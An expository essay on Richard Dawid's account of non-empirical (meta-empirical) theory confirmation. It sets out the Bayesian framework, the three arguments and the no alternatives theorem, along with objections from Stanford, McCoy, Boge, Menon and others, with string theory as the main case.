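# Non-empirical theory confirmation: Richard Dawid's three arguments and the objections to them

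## What it means to confirm a theory from outside its domain

Non-empirical theory confirmation is an account in the philosophy of science of how a theory can become more credible before anyone has tested its predictions. Richard Dawid, a philosopher at Stockholm University who began as a particle physicist, developed it in papers from 2006 onwards and in a 2013 book. Dawid holds that scientists can support a theory with observations other than tests of its predictions, such as the failure of a long search for rival theories. On the usual view, a theory earns belief only when experiments agree with its predictions, and until then scientists can only guess at its chances. Both physicists and philosophers have objected to Dawid's account, partly because he had string theory in mind.

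String theory is an attempt to describe all the known forces, including gravity, in a single framework. It replaces the point-like particles of earlier physics with tiny extended strings. On the standard picture, the strings are so small that their characteristic effects are many orders of magnitude beyond the reach of any experiment physicists can now imagine. Dawid pointed out in *Underdetermination and Theory Succession from the Perspective of String Theory* (2006) that string theory was about thirty years old and had no experimental support and no realistic prospect of getting any. Nobody understood it well enough to calculate specific predictions from it either. Yet string theorists and physicists in neighbouring fields treated it as well established because it had solved theoretical problems.

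In Luca Moretti's *Interview with Richard Dawid*, Dawid recalls spending two years as a high-energy physicist at Berkeley in the late 1990s, when new ideas were changing string theory quickly. Thinking about the philosophical questions these ideas raised, Dawid says, eventually prompted the move to philosophy. Most physicists in other fields were much more sceptical of string theory than its exponents. *On the Conflicting Assessments of the Current Status of String Theory* (Dawid 2008, published in a journal in 2009) traced this disagreement to a rift over how theories should be assessed.

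Dawid asked whether trust in string theory could be rational, and *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) is his book-length answer. One could instead attribute the trust to the beauty of the mathematics or to self-deceiving groupthink, two explanations that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book mentions as already in circulation. Dawid's idea is that scientists, who know there are possible theories they have not thought of, can still learn something about how many there are. The book's working title, "Delimiting the Unconceived", refers to this idea and became the title of Part I.

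### Confirmation as a rise in probability

Dawid works within Bayesian confirmation theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and asks how evidence should change them. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if and only if

$$P(H|E) > P(H)$$

that is, if H is more probable given E than it was before.

Suppose a physicist gives a new theory a 20 percent chance of being right. The theory implies that a certain signal will appear in a detector. If the theory is wrong, the signal still has a 50 percent chance of appearing. The overall probability of the signal is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the signal appears, the theory's probability rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33 percent, so the signal confirms the theory even though the theory is still more likely wrong than right.

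Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, writes out the general case in which H strictly implies E:

$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(\neg H)\,P(E|\neg H)}$$

If the physicist starts with some belief in H, is not already certain of it, and is not certain that E would happen even if H were false, the denominator is less than 1 and the probability of H goes up. It goes up because observing E rules out every rival theory that forbids E, including rivals nobody has thought of.

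Physicists often use "confirmed" in a much stronger sense, to mean established beyond reasonable doubt, at least for some range of conditions. To them, "non-empirical confirmation" can sound like the claim that a theory no longer needs experiments, and critics have complained of this. Dawid attributes the problem to physicists and philosophers using the word differently, and invites uneasy readers to substitute "non-empirical theory assessment".

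The Bayesian definition is also very easy to satisfy. If the signal in the example had a 99 percent chance of appearing even with the theory false, seeing it would still count as confirmation, though it would raise the theory's probability only from 20 percent to about 20.2 percent. Proving that an observation confirms a theory therefore doesn't show that the confirmation is large enough to matter. Dawid accepts this and sets a higher standard of significant confirmation, which requires the evidence to yield a substantial probability from a wide range of starting probabilities. If the signal had only a 1 percent chance of appearing with the theory false, a physicist who began at 20 percent would end at about 96 percent, and a more sceptical colleague who began at 5 percent would end at about 84 percent. Evidence that strong makes the theory probable even for people who began with quite different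 views, but no evidence can do so if the starting probability is low enough.

### Evidence that a theory does not predict

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) give three conditions for ordinary empirical evidence. The evidence falls within the theory's intended domain, meaning the kinds of observation the theory can predict. It stands in a logical or probabilistic relation to the theory. And somebody has observed it. The clicks in a particle detector that pointed to the top quark, an elementary particle, meet all three.

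When physicists have looked hard for a rival to some theory H for years and found none, their failed search meets only one of the three conditions, that of having been observed. It lies outside the intended domain of H. A theory of tides, for example, predicts the height of the water in a harbour, not how many other theories of tides oceanographers will invent. For the same reason, H does not imply the failure or make it probable. No calculation within string theory gives the chance that physicists would spend three decades without finding a competitor.

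The condition about a probabilistic relation has to be read narrowly. If the failed search, F, raises the probability that a theory succeeds, then by Bayes' theorem the theory's success also raises the probability of F. But the theory itself does not supply this relation. A physicist can use a theory H to work out P(E|H) for empirical evidence E, but cannot work out P(F|H) that way, and Dawid and colleagues add that no other scientific theory connects F to H either. The connection depends on a further hypothesis, that few or no rivals exist to be found. If that is true, a failed search is unsurprising, and the theory in hand is more likely to be the one that works.

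Dawid excludes elegance, beauty, simplicity and gut feeling, though they do much to make physicists fond of a theory. One reason is that nobody has a clear measure of them. The other is that an argument from beauty rests only on the theory itself, so the link between beauty and success becomes a dogma that no observation could correct. Dawid requires non-empirical confirmation to start from an observation about the world beyond "the system made up of scientists and their theories".

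Taken literally, that last phrase would exclude the failed search, because the search is a fact about scientists. The requirement makes better sense as a demand for a fact about how research went that could have turned out otherwise and that nobody could derive from the theory's equations. Dawid describes the failed search in roughly those terms earlier in the same paper.

"Non-empirical" is not an ideal name for F, since F is something people observe. By 2020 Dawid had changed the label to "meta-empirical". His reply to critics from that year is titled *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, though its keywords still include the old name. The evidence is "meta-empirical" because it consists of observations about the research process. The related phrase "meta-empirical theory assessment" is broader. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) explain in *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment* that it also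 includes cases where observations about research help scientists judge what ordinary data show.

Dawid gives an example of this in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference. In the late 1990s two groups measured the brightness and redshift of distant supernovae (exploding stars) and found a pattern suggesting that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The pattern was beyond doubt, but the inference to acceleration was less secure, and physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations, or making them look unlikely, before most of them accepted it. They still had to judge that there was no further explanation they had not thought of. Dawid argues that if this judgement has value when there are data, it would be odd to call it worthless when there are none.

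The argument does seem to rule out a blanket dismissal. It shows less about how much support a judgement about unknown explanations can give by itself, because in the supernova case that judgement came on top of striking measurements, and a widening body of data later left less room for alternatives.

### Viability instead of truth

Bayesians usually speak of the probability that a hypothesis is true, but Dawid speaks of the probability that it is viable. He calls a theory viable if its predictions agree with all the data that could be collected within a stated range of experiments. In particle physics, the range might be all experiments up to a certain energy. Viability is a stronger condition than agreement with existing data, because it also covers measurements nobody has made, but it is weaker than truth.

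The standard model of particle physics shows why the difference between truth and viability matters. It describes the known particles and every force except gravity, and its predictions have been extremely successful. But physicists know that a more fundamental theory must replace it at the Planck scale, the enormous energies at which gravity becomes important for individual particles. Quantum field theories such as the standard model also get their predictions from the first few terms of an infinite series, and physicists strongly suspect that the full series does not converge. Someone who thinks such a theory is strictly speaking inconsistent should give it zero probability of being true, and under Bayes' theorem no evidence can then raise that probability. The same person can still say that the standard model is very probably viable up to the energies that colliders reach.

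Dawid has another reason for assessing a theory's viability rather than its truth, which concerns how to measure the strength of confirmation. Experimenters can agree on a statistical threshold in advance and announce a result when the data pass it. A failed search for alternative theories has no such threshold, so judging its significance requires estimating, at least roughly, how probable the theory has become in absolute terms. That is hopeless for truth, because philosophers disagree about whether even the best-tested theories are true and no experiment will settle the matter, but further testing can bear on whether a theory is viable.

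Dawid and colleagues make a similar choice under another name. They write T for the proposition that H is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with past and future observations, and ask whether P(T|F) > P(T). If T were the proposition that H is true, anyone could create endless rivals to H by adding variables that don't affect any observation. Dawid and colleagues avoid this by counting theories with identical predictions as one theory.

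Defining confirmation in terms of viability also keeps empty theories from being confirmed. A theory that predicts nothing within some range trivially agrees with all the data there, so its probability of being viable is already 1 and no evidence can raise it. The account therefore applies only to theories that have testable consequences, or that physicists expect will have them once the theory is better understood. String theory is supposed to be of the second kind.

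Under this definition, any claim that a theory is viable depends on the range one picks, and for string theory the range has to be very large. Dawid says in Moretti's interview that physicists want to know whether the theory agrees with the data at its own characteristic scale. Viability is a more modest notion than truth, but calling string theory probably viable in this sense still means predicting the results of experiments that no one knows how to perform.

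### The three arguments and how far they reach

Dawid offers three arguments for thinking a theory is more likely to be viable. The no alternatives argument is that scientists have searched extensively for rivals to the theory and found none. The meta-inductive argument is that similar theories in the field have tended to succeed when scientists tested them. The unexpected explanation argument is that the theory, which scientists built for one problem, turned out to solve others.

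Early versions of all three arguments appear in the 2006 paper, as reasons for string theorists' confidence. Dawid then thought that only the lack of alternatives was direct evidence against unknown rivals, and that past success and unexpected explanations gave confidence in other ways. In the later account, all three arguments work by supporting the same hypothesis, that a theory has few rivals.

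Dawid does not think that these arguments can settle whether a theory is viable. According to the 2017 paper, no field of science has had a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation, and none is to be expected in physics. Dawid compares non-empirical confirmation to testimony. Seeing something differs from hearing about it, and the best way to check a report is to go and look, but a dense enough web of reliable reports can justify taking a fact for granted. Whether such a web exists is a question of fact. If some form of non-empirical confirmation had been in constant use for generations and had never failed, it would be irrational not to rely on it. No form has such a record, and in the letter to Inference Dawid calls empirical confirmation "the ultimate judge over a theory's fate".

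Experiments test non-empirical confirmation itself as well as the theory it supports. If physicists trust a theory on non-empirical grounds and it then passes its tests, they have more reason to trust such grounds the next time, and if it fails they have less. For string theory this check may be very far off, but Dawid assumes that it will be possible one day. For a multiverse, a collection of universes most of which nobody could ever observe, part of the check will never be possible. Physicists can test what a multiverse theory predicts about our own universe, but they cannot find out whether non-empirical arguments are reliable about the others. Dawid sees a case for keeping such arguments out of the multiverse debate and a case for admitting them at a higher risk of error, and he does not choose between them.

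## How many rival theories there could be

Each of Dawid's three arguments supports a theory through the limits hypothesis, that few or no rival theories exist for a given problem and range of experiments. To support that hypothesis, scientists would have to put some bound on the number of theories nobody has thought of, and it isn't obvious what could count as evidence for such a bound.

### Rivals that a future test could separate

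The worry that data leave room for unknown theories is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who warned against accepting a hypothesis merely because it fits all the known facts. Mill wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes both fit the facts, and that there are probably a thousand more that human minds are not equipped to conceive.

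Much of the later debate has been about an extreme kind of rival, one that no test could distinguish from the original theory. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so no observation can favour one version over the other. Some philosophers have offered recipes for producing such a rival to any theory. One recipe is to assert that the theory's observable consequences are all true but the theory itself is false.

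Dawid sets these rivals aside by defining scientific underdetermination as the extent to which current data fit different theories that future tests could tell apart. The restriction makes sense because Dawid asks whether a theory is viable, not whether it is true. If Newton's mechanics with a resting universe is viable, so is the version with a drifting universe.

Local scientific underdetermination is narrower still, because Dawid counts theories as different only if some experiment within a stated range could distinguish them. Two theories that agree about everything a particle collider can measure and differ only at the Planck scale count as one theory when the question is viability at collider energies, but as two when it is viability at the Planck scale. The number of rivals a theory has therefore depends on the range, and the claim that it has few is incomplete without a stated range.

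Lawrence Sklar made a similar distinction in 1975, which Vogel (1992) explains in *Sklar on Methodological Conservatism*. Underdetermination is "transient" when the present evidence cannot decide between two theories but later evidence might, and "radical" when no possible evidence could. Sklar thought that people who already believe a theory may keep believing it when an equally well-supported rival turns up. Vogel disagrees, and imagines a physicist who blames the noise in a signal on fluctuations in the magnetic field because nothing else comes to mind. Vogel thinks the physicist should suspend judgement after realising that a vibrating component would produce exactly the same noise.

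That seems right. And if one equally good rival is enough to unsettle a belief, then a strong reason to expect such a rival should also unsettle it, even before anyone can describe the rival.

Kyle Stanford argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that the history of science provides such a reason. He held that the recipes for untestable rivals only restate familiar philosophical puzzles, and that doubt about current theories doesn't need them if there are repeatedly unconceived alternatives, theories that fit the existing evidence just as well but that nobody has yet thought of. For example, mechanics went from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, and then today's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence at each stage also strongly supported later theories that no one had yet conceived.

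Many philosophers reply that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a theory. In Philip Kitcher's words, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Stanford's cases count against this reply, because earlier scientists could not have produced the rival either, even though it existed.

If Stanford is right about science in general, the limits hypothesis starts out improbable for any particular theory. The definition of viability weakens this challenge somewhat. Newtonian mechanics is still reliable for slow bodies in weak gravity, so a physicist in 1800 who called it viable in that range would have been right, although nobody had conceived of relativity. But the physicist would not have known where the range ended. The definition weakens the challenge least for theories with the largest range, such as string theory.

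To complete his answer, Dawid has to argue that fields differ and that evidence about a particular field can outweigh the general record. As early as 2006, he argued that string theory gives physicists grounds to weaken the "principle of scientific underdetermination", the usual assumption that the available data leave the choice of theory open. In the resulting picture, scientific progress no longer consists of one theory replacing another.

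### From a fact about research to a theory's chances

Data that agree with a theory cannot establish that it has few rivals, because they support any unconceived rival that fits them equally well. Dawid therefore looks for evidence outside the theory's intended domain, and connects it to the theory in two steps. Let F be an observation about the research process, Y the limits hypothesis, and T the statement that the theory is viable. First, F is more likely if Y is true. If there are no rivals, for instance, scientists who look for them will find none. Second, the theory is more likely to be viable if Y is true, because there are fewer other theories that might be the viable one instead. In symbols,

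$$P(F|Y) > P(F|\neg Y) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T|Y) > P(T|\neg Y)$$

It is tempting to conclude at once that F raises the probability of T, but two such links do not always make a chain. Learning that a zoo animal is a penguin raises the probability that it is a bird, and the zoo's birds are likelier to be able to fly than its other animals, yet penguins cannot fly. The conclusion does follow if F bears on T only through Y, so that someone who already knew whether Y was true would learn nothing more about T from F. In that case

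$$P(T|F) - P(T) = [P(T|Y) - P(T|\neg Y)] \times [P(Y|F) - P(Y)]$$

and both brackets are positive.

Suppose a physicist gives the limits hypothesis a 30 percent chance. An observation about research has an 80 percent chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, so making the observation raises the hypothesis's probability to about 46 percent. If the theory has a 60 percent chance of being viable when rivals are few and a 10 percent chance when they are many, its probability rises from 25 percent to about 33 percent. The theory gains about 8 percentage points, while the hypothesis gains about 16. The theory can never gain more than the hypothesis, because its gain is the hypothesis's gain multiplied by the difference between the theory's two chances of being viable, which is at most 1.

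In 2018 Dawid gave a rough argument for the second step. He assumed that some acceptable scientific theory is viable, that every unconceived rival has about the same chance of being that theory, and that the known theory has no better chance than they do. Scientists have then, in effect, picked one theory at random from all those that fit the data. With four unconceived rivals the theory's chance is one in five, and with ninety-nine it is one in a hundred. Dawid defends treating the theories equally by pointing out that physicists do not hold a new rival's late arrival against it if its merits are comparable. Vogel's example of the noisy signal fits the same pattern.

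The assumption that the draw is random is still a strong one. Anyone who thinks that training and background knowledge lead scientists to the better theories first will reject it, and can then trust a theory even if it has many rivals.

### What a serious argument needs

Dawid requires a serious non-empirical argument to start from an observation about the world, connect that observation to the theory through a further hypothesis, and concern a theory that has testable consequences, at least in prospect. Failed searches for rivals, past successes and unexpected explanations all meet the second condition through the same hypothesis about Y, the number of possible rivals, since each is more likely if rivals are few.

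Elegance and gut feeling fail the first condition. If an advocate of elegance tried to repair the argument by showing that elegant theories have done well in past tests, the record of those tests would be the evidence, and the advocate would still need a way to measure elegance.

Dean Rickles's proposal is harder to dismiss. In a 2013 article on superstring theory, he suggested that a physical theory gains credibility from "mathematical fertility", its tendency to lead to new mathematics. Whether a theory has led to new mathematics is a fact about how research went, so the proposal can meet Dawid's first condition. But it is hard to find a Y that makes fertility likely and also makes the theory more likely to be viable.

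One candidate is that the world is complex, so theories able to describe it produce rich mathematics. But a theory of a world more complex than ours might produce even richer mathematics. Dawid gives the example of a nineteenth-century mathematician who found space with very many dimensions a fertile subject because it went beyond what seemed physically realistic. Dawid leaves open the possibility that somebody will find a candidate that works. Without one, nobody can say whether fertility should raise or lower confidence in a theory.

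### Counting theories nobody has written

Saying that a theory has few or many rivals assumes that theories can be counted, and without restrictions on what counts as a theory, there are infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new point eliminates infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain. If every curve counted as a theory, the known theory would be one of infinitely many, and a failed search for rivals could do little to support it.

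One way to reduce the number is to count theories that make the same predictions within the range as one. This avoids some hard questions about when two formulations are really the same theory. Newtonian gravity, for example, has a version in which gravity is a field and another in which spacetime is curved. Dawid's count is the same whether these are two theories or one. John Earman has presented them as rivals that no evidence can separate, whereas John Norton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, regards them as one theory in two notations.

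Besides merging theories that make the same predictions, the account has to treat different values of a parameter as details within a single theory. Before 2012 physicists did not know the mass of the Higgs particle, and each possible mass leads to different predictions, so a strict count would turn one idea into infinitely many theories. The rule is sensible because a search for rivals is a search for new ideas, and experimenters can measure a parameter without anyone having a new idea. Physicists seem to think this way too. Dawid notes that before the discovery they were confident in the general Higgs mechanism, while the details of the model stayed open.

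The rule helps only where physicists agree on what is a detail and what is a new theory. McCoy (2021) points out in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* that cosmic inflation, the hypothesis that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast, has few serious rivals but a great many models. The number of competing theories therefore depends on whether each model counts as a separate theory.

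In a 2018 discussion of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between two classes of particles, Dawid counted individual models and observed that there are too many for anyone to trust a particular one. Counting individual models and counting general theories are both reasonable, but they support different conclusions. A lack of rivals to inflation in general is a reason to expect some kind of inflation, but not to believe the predictions of a particular model.

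The other way to reduce the number of rivals is to restrict what counts as an acceptable theory. Dawid excludes theories that are badly inconsistent, predict nothing, or fail to reproduce the successes of well-tested theories. Radin Dardashti's *Physics without Experiments?* (2019) stresses how strongly Dawid's method relies on a "space" of possible theories. Dardashti has objected that such criteria are too vague to make the claim of few rivals definite.

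Daniele Oriti raises the same objection in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017). Oriti agrees that confidence in any theory requires limits on its rivals, but takes it for granted that there are possible rivals nobody has developed. Oriti thinks working scientists should mainly care about the alternatives somebody has developed, even poorly, and should put their effort into building more.

The critics are right that there is no exact number of rival theories, but the two-step mechanism only requires that scientists can tell roughly whether rivals are few or many under fixed rules. That judgment depends heavily on the rules, because anyone can reduce the number of rivals by tightening the requirements on an acceptable theory. Scientists would then need to ask whether nature conforms to those requirements.

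### The same hypothesis behind ordinary evidence

Dawid replied in 2018 that this kind of vagueness has not stopped physicists from trusting well-tested theories, although their trust also depends on the limits hypothesis. The argument starts from a familiar philosophical example. Someone hears scratching behind the wooden panelling on a wall and notices that breadcrumbs left on the floor in the evening are gone by morning. The possible explanations are endless and include goblins and an extraterrestrial attack, but the person confidently concludes that there is a mouse.

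The confidence comes from a well-tested general picture of the world, in which goblins do not exist, odd noises in flats hardly ever lead to fundamental discoveries, and mice have been in this flat before. Even a cause that nobody has thought of is unlikely, given this picture.

This method does not work in fundamental physics. Physicists look for a new theory when data conflict with the established one, so they cannot use the established theory to judge how likely the possible replacements are. Suppose a new theory fits the data. Whether physicists should trust its next prediction depends on how likely it is that another theory that fits the same data will correctly predict the next measurement instead, and they cannot determine that from the data they have.

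Yet physicists rely on such predictions all the time. After the discovery of the Higgs particle, they had to include its indirect effects when calculating collision rates, even at energies too low to produce it. They search for new particles by comparing measured rates with calculated ones, so an error in those calculations would ruin the search. Dawid concludes that even the closest agreement with the data gives no reason to trust a theory's further predictions unless scientists can also judge that the theory has few rivals.

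As with the supernova measurements, the argument gives less support to an untested theory. Dawid himself holds that striking agreement with data is by far the strongest ground for thinking that a theory has few rivals, because few theories could have matched the data. Vagueness about how to count rivals may do little harm when precise measurements have already excluded most of them, but it may do much more when there are no measurements.

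### Eliminating rivals nobody has listed

McCoy reaches a similar conclusion by examining eliminative reasoning, a method that looks thoroughly empirical. It consists of listing the possible explanations, using evidence to rule out all but one, and accepting that one. Some philosophers have described Einstein's route to general relativity in this way. On their account, one starts with all equations that make a measure of gravity proportional to the energy and momentum of matter, then requires that the equations keep their form in every coordinate system, agree with Newton's theory under ordinary conditions, and conserve energy and momentum. Only Einstein's equations meet all these requirements.

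McCoy sees no particular problem with eliminating theories from a list. The weak point is the list itself, because if the right theory is not on it, the theory that survives elimination will be wrong. Norton, who defends the method, recommends a list so large and general that nobody would seriously dispute it. But evidence could never narrow a list of every logically possible theory down to anything informative, and a shorter list needs a reason for leaving theories out. Jon Dorling, another defender, suggests that the list can come from an earlier round of elimination, but that round needs a list too, so the same problem arises. McCoy thinks these defences give scientists reasons to work with a list, but no reason to believe that the right theory is on it.

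According to McCoy, evidence about the search for alternatives can supply the missing reason. If a thorough Easter egg hunt in a fixed area turns up few eggs or none, people rightly conclude that few or none remain. A thorough search for rival theories provides the same kind of evidence, and it can also count against a theory if it turns up many rivals. Physicists put little work into finding rivals to general relativity in the years after Einstein proposed it. When they searched in earnest, they found what Earman calls a "veritable 'zoo'" of them, and he concluded that physicists of earlier decades had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability.

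Earman also holds that exploring the possibilities constantly reveals new ones. McCoy replies that scientists sometimes find many alternatives and sometimes very few. A failure to find alternatives may have other explanations, such as lack of effort. These weaken the evidence, but nothing shows that they make it negligible in every case.

That is a good answer to anyone who rejects such evidence on principle, but the egg hunt makes the case look easier than it is. A child knows what an egg looks like and where the garden ends, while a physicist looking for new theories doesn't know precisely what would count as one or what range of possibilities to search. The comparison therefore holds only as far as the requirements on an acceptable theory are clear.

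McCoy extends the point to Jean Perrin's widely admired argument for atoms, which relied on the agreement between many independent measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. The philosopher Chris Smeenk holds that such agreement would arguably be very improbable if there were no atoms. McCoy answers that this judgement is only a plausible guess without evidence about what other theories of matter there could be.

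### Boge's dilemma for selective realists

Boge (2025), in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, finds evidence of this kind in the defence of scientific realism. Realists think the success of mature theories is a reason to believe their claims about unobservable things. Boge argues against them using premises about how evidence for a theory bears on its parts, meaning the substantial claims it entails.

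The first premise is a local form of holism, on which scientists can confirm the parts of a general theory only by confirming the whole theory. Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, entail that certain fields exist. That claim alone doesn't predict what a meter near a wire will read, because it leaves out how the fields behave. The equations also predict nothing without some account of what the fields are. Boge makes a similar case for plate tectonics, where the evidence that rigid plates exist comes from how they move.

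The second premise, a fact about probability, is that a theory cannot be more probable than anything it entails. In Boge's example, one part of a theory has a probability of 40 percent, and a piece of evidence doesn't change that. The same evidence raises the probability of the whole theory, but only to 40 percent. Further evidence cannot raise the theory's probability above that unless it also raises the part's. So if the theory's success doesn't make some of its parts more probable, the theory can become no more probable than the least probable of those parts.

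Boge's third and fourth premises answer realists who say that a theory's success does raise the probability of its parts. The third is that success can raise a part's probability only if the evidence does not support a rival theory without that part at least as well. The fourth is that such a rival typically exists. Boge draws here on Stanford's unconceived alternatives and on Greg Frost-Arnold's observation that evidence has often misled scientists. The naturalists Needham and Buffon, for example, saw bacteria moving in boiled and sealed gravy and concluded that life had arisen from lifeless matter. Scientists today attribute the motion to jostling by molecules. Given both premises, a theory's success typically fails to raise the probability of some of its parts, so the ceiling typically holds.

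Selective realists reply that they believe only those parts of a theory that survive its replacement. Maxwell's equations kept their form when quantum electrodynamics replaced the classical theory, so the evidence for both theories seems to support the equations.

Boge again appeals to holism, arguing that the bare equations have no testable consequences, so evidence cannot support them directly. Selective realists could add an account of the fields broad enough to cover both the classical and the quantum version, but they could then broaden it after every future change, and nothing would ever count against it. The only remaining evidence is that the equations survived. This is meta-empirical evidence because it is a fact about the history of research, not a measurement of any field.

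Selective realists might instead adopt the rule that if a part belongs to two theories, each with its own supporting evidence, then both bodies of evidence support the part. Boge proves that, under modest assumptions, anyone who accepts this rule must still treat the part's reappearance as raising its probability.

Selective realists must therefore accept meta-empirical evidence or give up their reply to holism. Boge counts this against selective realism because meta-empirical confirmation is controversial. Boge suggests that scientists accept Maxwell's equations as a basis for further work without taking the equations' survival as a sign of truth. Boge can allow that survival matters in some way because, unlike Dawid, he does not regard every rise in probability as confirmation.

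The argument can also be reversed: someone who is sure that the surviving equations deserve belief now has a reason to accept meta-empirical evidence. Boge acknowledges that defenders of such evidence could use the result this way. It would help Dawid less than it might appear to. The survival of an equation is a different observation from a failed search for rivals, and selective realists want it to support truth, not just viability. The argument also needs the premise that the evidence typically supports some different theory at least equally well. If that holds for rivals that experiments within the relevant range could tell apart, the limits hypothesis is typically false.

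## The no alternatives argument

Scientists often take a long, unsuccessful search for rivals to their theory as a reason to trust it. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger compare this reasoning with that of Sherlock Holmes, who rules out every impossible explanation of a crime and accepts the one that remains, however improbable. Palaeontologists and archaeologists often reason in a similar way, because the events they study left few traces and nobody can test their theories completely. Particle physicists also reasoned this way when they trusted the Higgs mechanism long before anyone had detected the Higgs particle.

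Holmes concludes that the remaining explanation is true, whereas Dawid and colleagues conclude only that the failed search for alternatives is one reason in the theory's favour. Even this weaker conclusion needs a defence. As van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* points out, the lack of another suspect is not usually enough for a conviction in court.

### Four variables and five assumptions

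To prove that a failed search can confirm a theory, Dawid and colleagues replace the limits hypothesis, which is either true or false, with the number of rivals. They also add a variable for how hard the problem is. Their model of a theory H has four variables:

- T is the statement that H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with past and future observations.
- Y is the number of rivals. A rival has to meet the same theoretical requirements as H, fit the existing data, and differ from H in its predictions for some set of future experiments. Y<sub>k</sub> means that there are exactly k rivals.
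- F is the statement that scientists have not yet found a rival.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what mathematics, computers and experiments they have. D<sub>j</sub> is the j-th level of difficulty, and higher levels are harder.

Y stood for the limits hypothesis in Dawid's general account, but here it is a number.

Dawid and colleagues connect the variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Arrows run from Y to both T and F, and from D to F. No arrow joins T and F, because H does not predict how a search for its rivals will go. In the lecture slides *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Hartmann (2016) compares Y to smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers are a sign that someone is at risk of heart disease, though neither causes the other.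 A doctor who already knows whether a patient smokes learns nothing more about that risk from the patient's fingers.

Write y<sub>k</sub> for the probability that there are k rivals and d<sub>j</sub> for the probability of difficulty level j. Let t<sub>k</sub> be the probability that H is adequate if it has k rivals, and f<sub>kj</sub> the probability that the search fails if there are k rivals and the difficulty is j. The proof needs five assumptions:

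- A1: $T \perp F \mid Y$. Someone who already knows the number of rivals learns nothing more about whether H is adequate from the failed search.
- A2: $D \perp Y$. The difficulty of the problem carries no information about the number of rivals.
- A3: $f_{kj}$ never rises as k grows and never falls as j grows. Extra rivals do not make the search more likely to fail, and extra difficulty does not make it less likely to fail.
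- A4: $t_k$ never rises as k grows. Extra rivals do not make H more likely to be adequate.
- A5: There are two numbers i < k, both of them possible, for which $t_i > t_k$ and, at some possible level of difficulty, $f_{ij} > f_{kj}$. In other words, the number of rivals makes a real difference at least once.

Dawid and colleagues consider A1 and A2 the most important assumptions and find both very reasonable. They defend A2 by defining D to include only influences on the search that are unrelated to the number of rivals. They justify A4 by noting that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from several that fit the data. Scientists often start with a theory that is wrong but fruitful, such as Bohr's early model of the atom.

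### Why a failed search raises the probability

F confirms T if the two are more likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent, that is, if P(T,F) is greater than P(T)P(F). Under A1 and A2, these probabilities are

$$P(T)=\sum_k y_k t_k, \qquad P(F)=\sum_{i,j} d_j y_i f_{ij}, \qquad P(T,F)=\sum_{i,j} d_j y_i t_i f_{ij}$$

The probabilities y<sub>k</sub> add up to 1, so multiplying P(T,F) by their sum changes nothing. Subtracting P(T)P(F) then gives

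$$\Delta = P(T,F)-P(T)P(F)=\sum_{i,j,k} d_j y_i y_k f_{ij}(t_i-t_k)$$

Every pair of different numbers appears twice in this sum, once as (i, k) and once as (k, i). The key step is to add the two entries together:

$$f_{ij}(t_i-t_k)+f_{kj}(t_k-t_i)=(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj})$$

The whole sum becomes

$$\Delta=\sum_j\sum_{i<k} d_j\, y_i y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj})$$

When i is less than k, t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>k</sub> is non-negative by A4, and f<sub>ij</sub> − f<sub>kj</sub> is non-negative by A3. At least one term is positive by A5, so Δ is positive, and the failed search raises the probability of T by Δ/P(F).

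Every term in the formula contains the product y<sub>i</sub>y<sub>k</sub>, which is zero for anyone who is certain how many rivals there are. Hartmann notes that such a person gets no confirmation from F. But a physicist who is sure that there is at least one rival, and doesn't know whether there is one or a hundred, still has a reason to trust the theory more after a long failed search.

### Infinitely many rivals

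Many philosophers hold that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. Dawid and colleagues allow for this in a second theorem. They add the possibility Y = ∞ and extend A3 and A4 to it, so that infinitely many rivals make neither T nor F more likely than a finite number would. F then still confirms T as long as

$$P(Y=\infty)<1$$

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 90 percent chance of infinitely many rivals and a 10 percent chance of none. If there are infinitely many, the theory has no chance of being adequate, but a search for rivals has a 50 percent chance of finding none. If the search finds none, the theory's probability rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. For a sceptic who began 99 percent sure of infinitely many rivals, it would rise from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

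Dawid and colleagues conclude that only a "dogmatic skeptic", who is certain that there are infinitely many rivals, can deny that the argument is valid. They think it matters more to convince an open-minded sceptic. Hartmann adds that the philosophers' point about infinity may justify assigning some probability to there being infinitely many rivals without justifying certainty.

Whether it is dogmatic to be certain that a theory has infinitely many alternatives depends on how one counts theories. Someone who counts every curve through a set of data points as a separate theory is right to be certain, so the theorem is useful only under counting rules that group such curves together.

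The model also establishes only some increase in the theory's probability, and Dawid and colleagues concede in their popular account that this increase may be tiny. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the model cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that a field's success makes the starting probabilities needed for a larger increase plausible.

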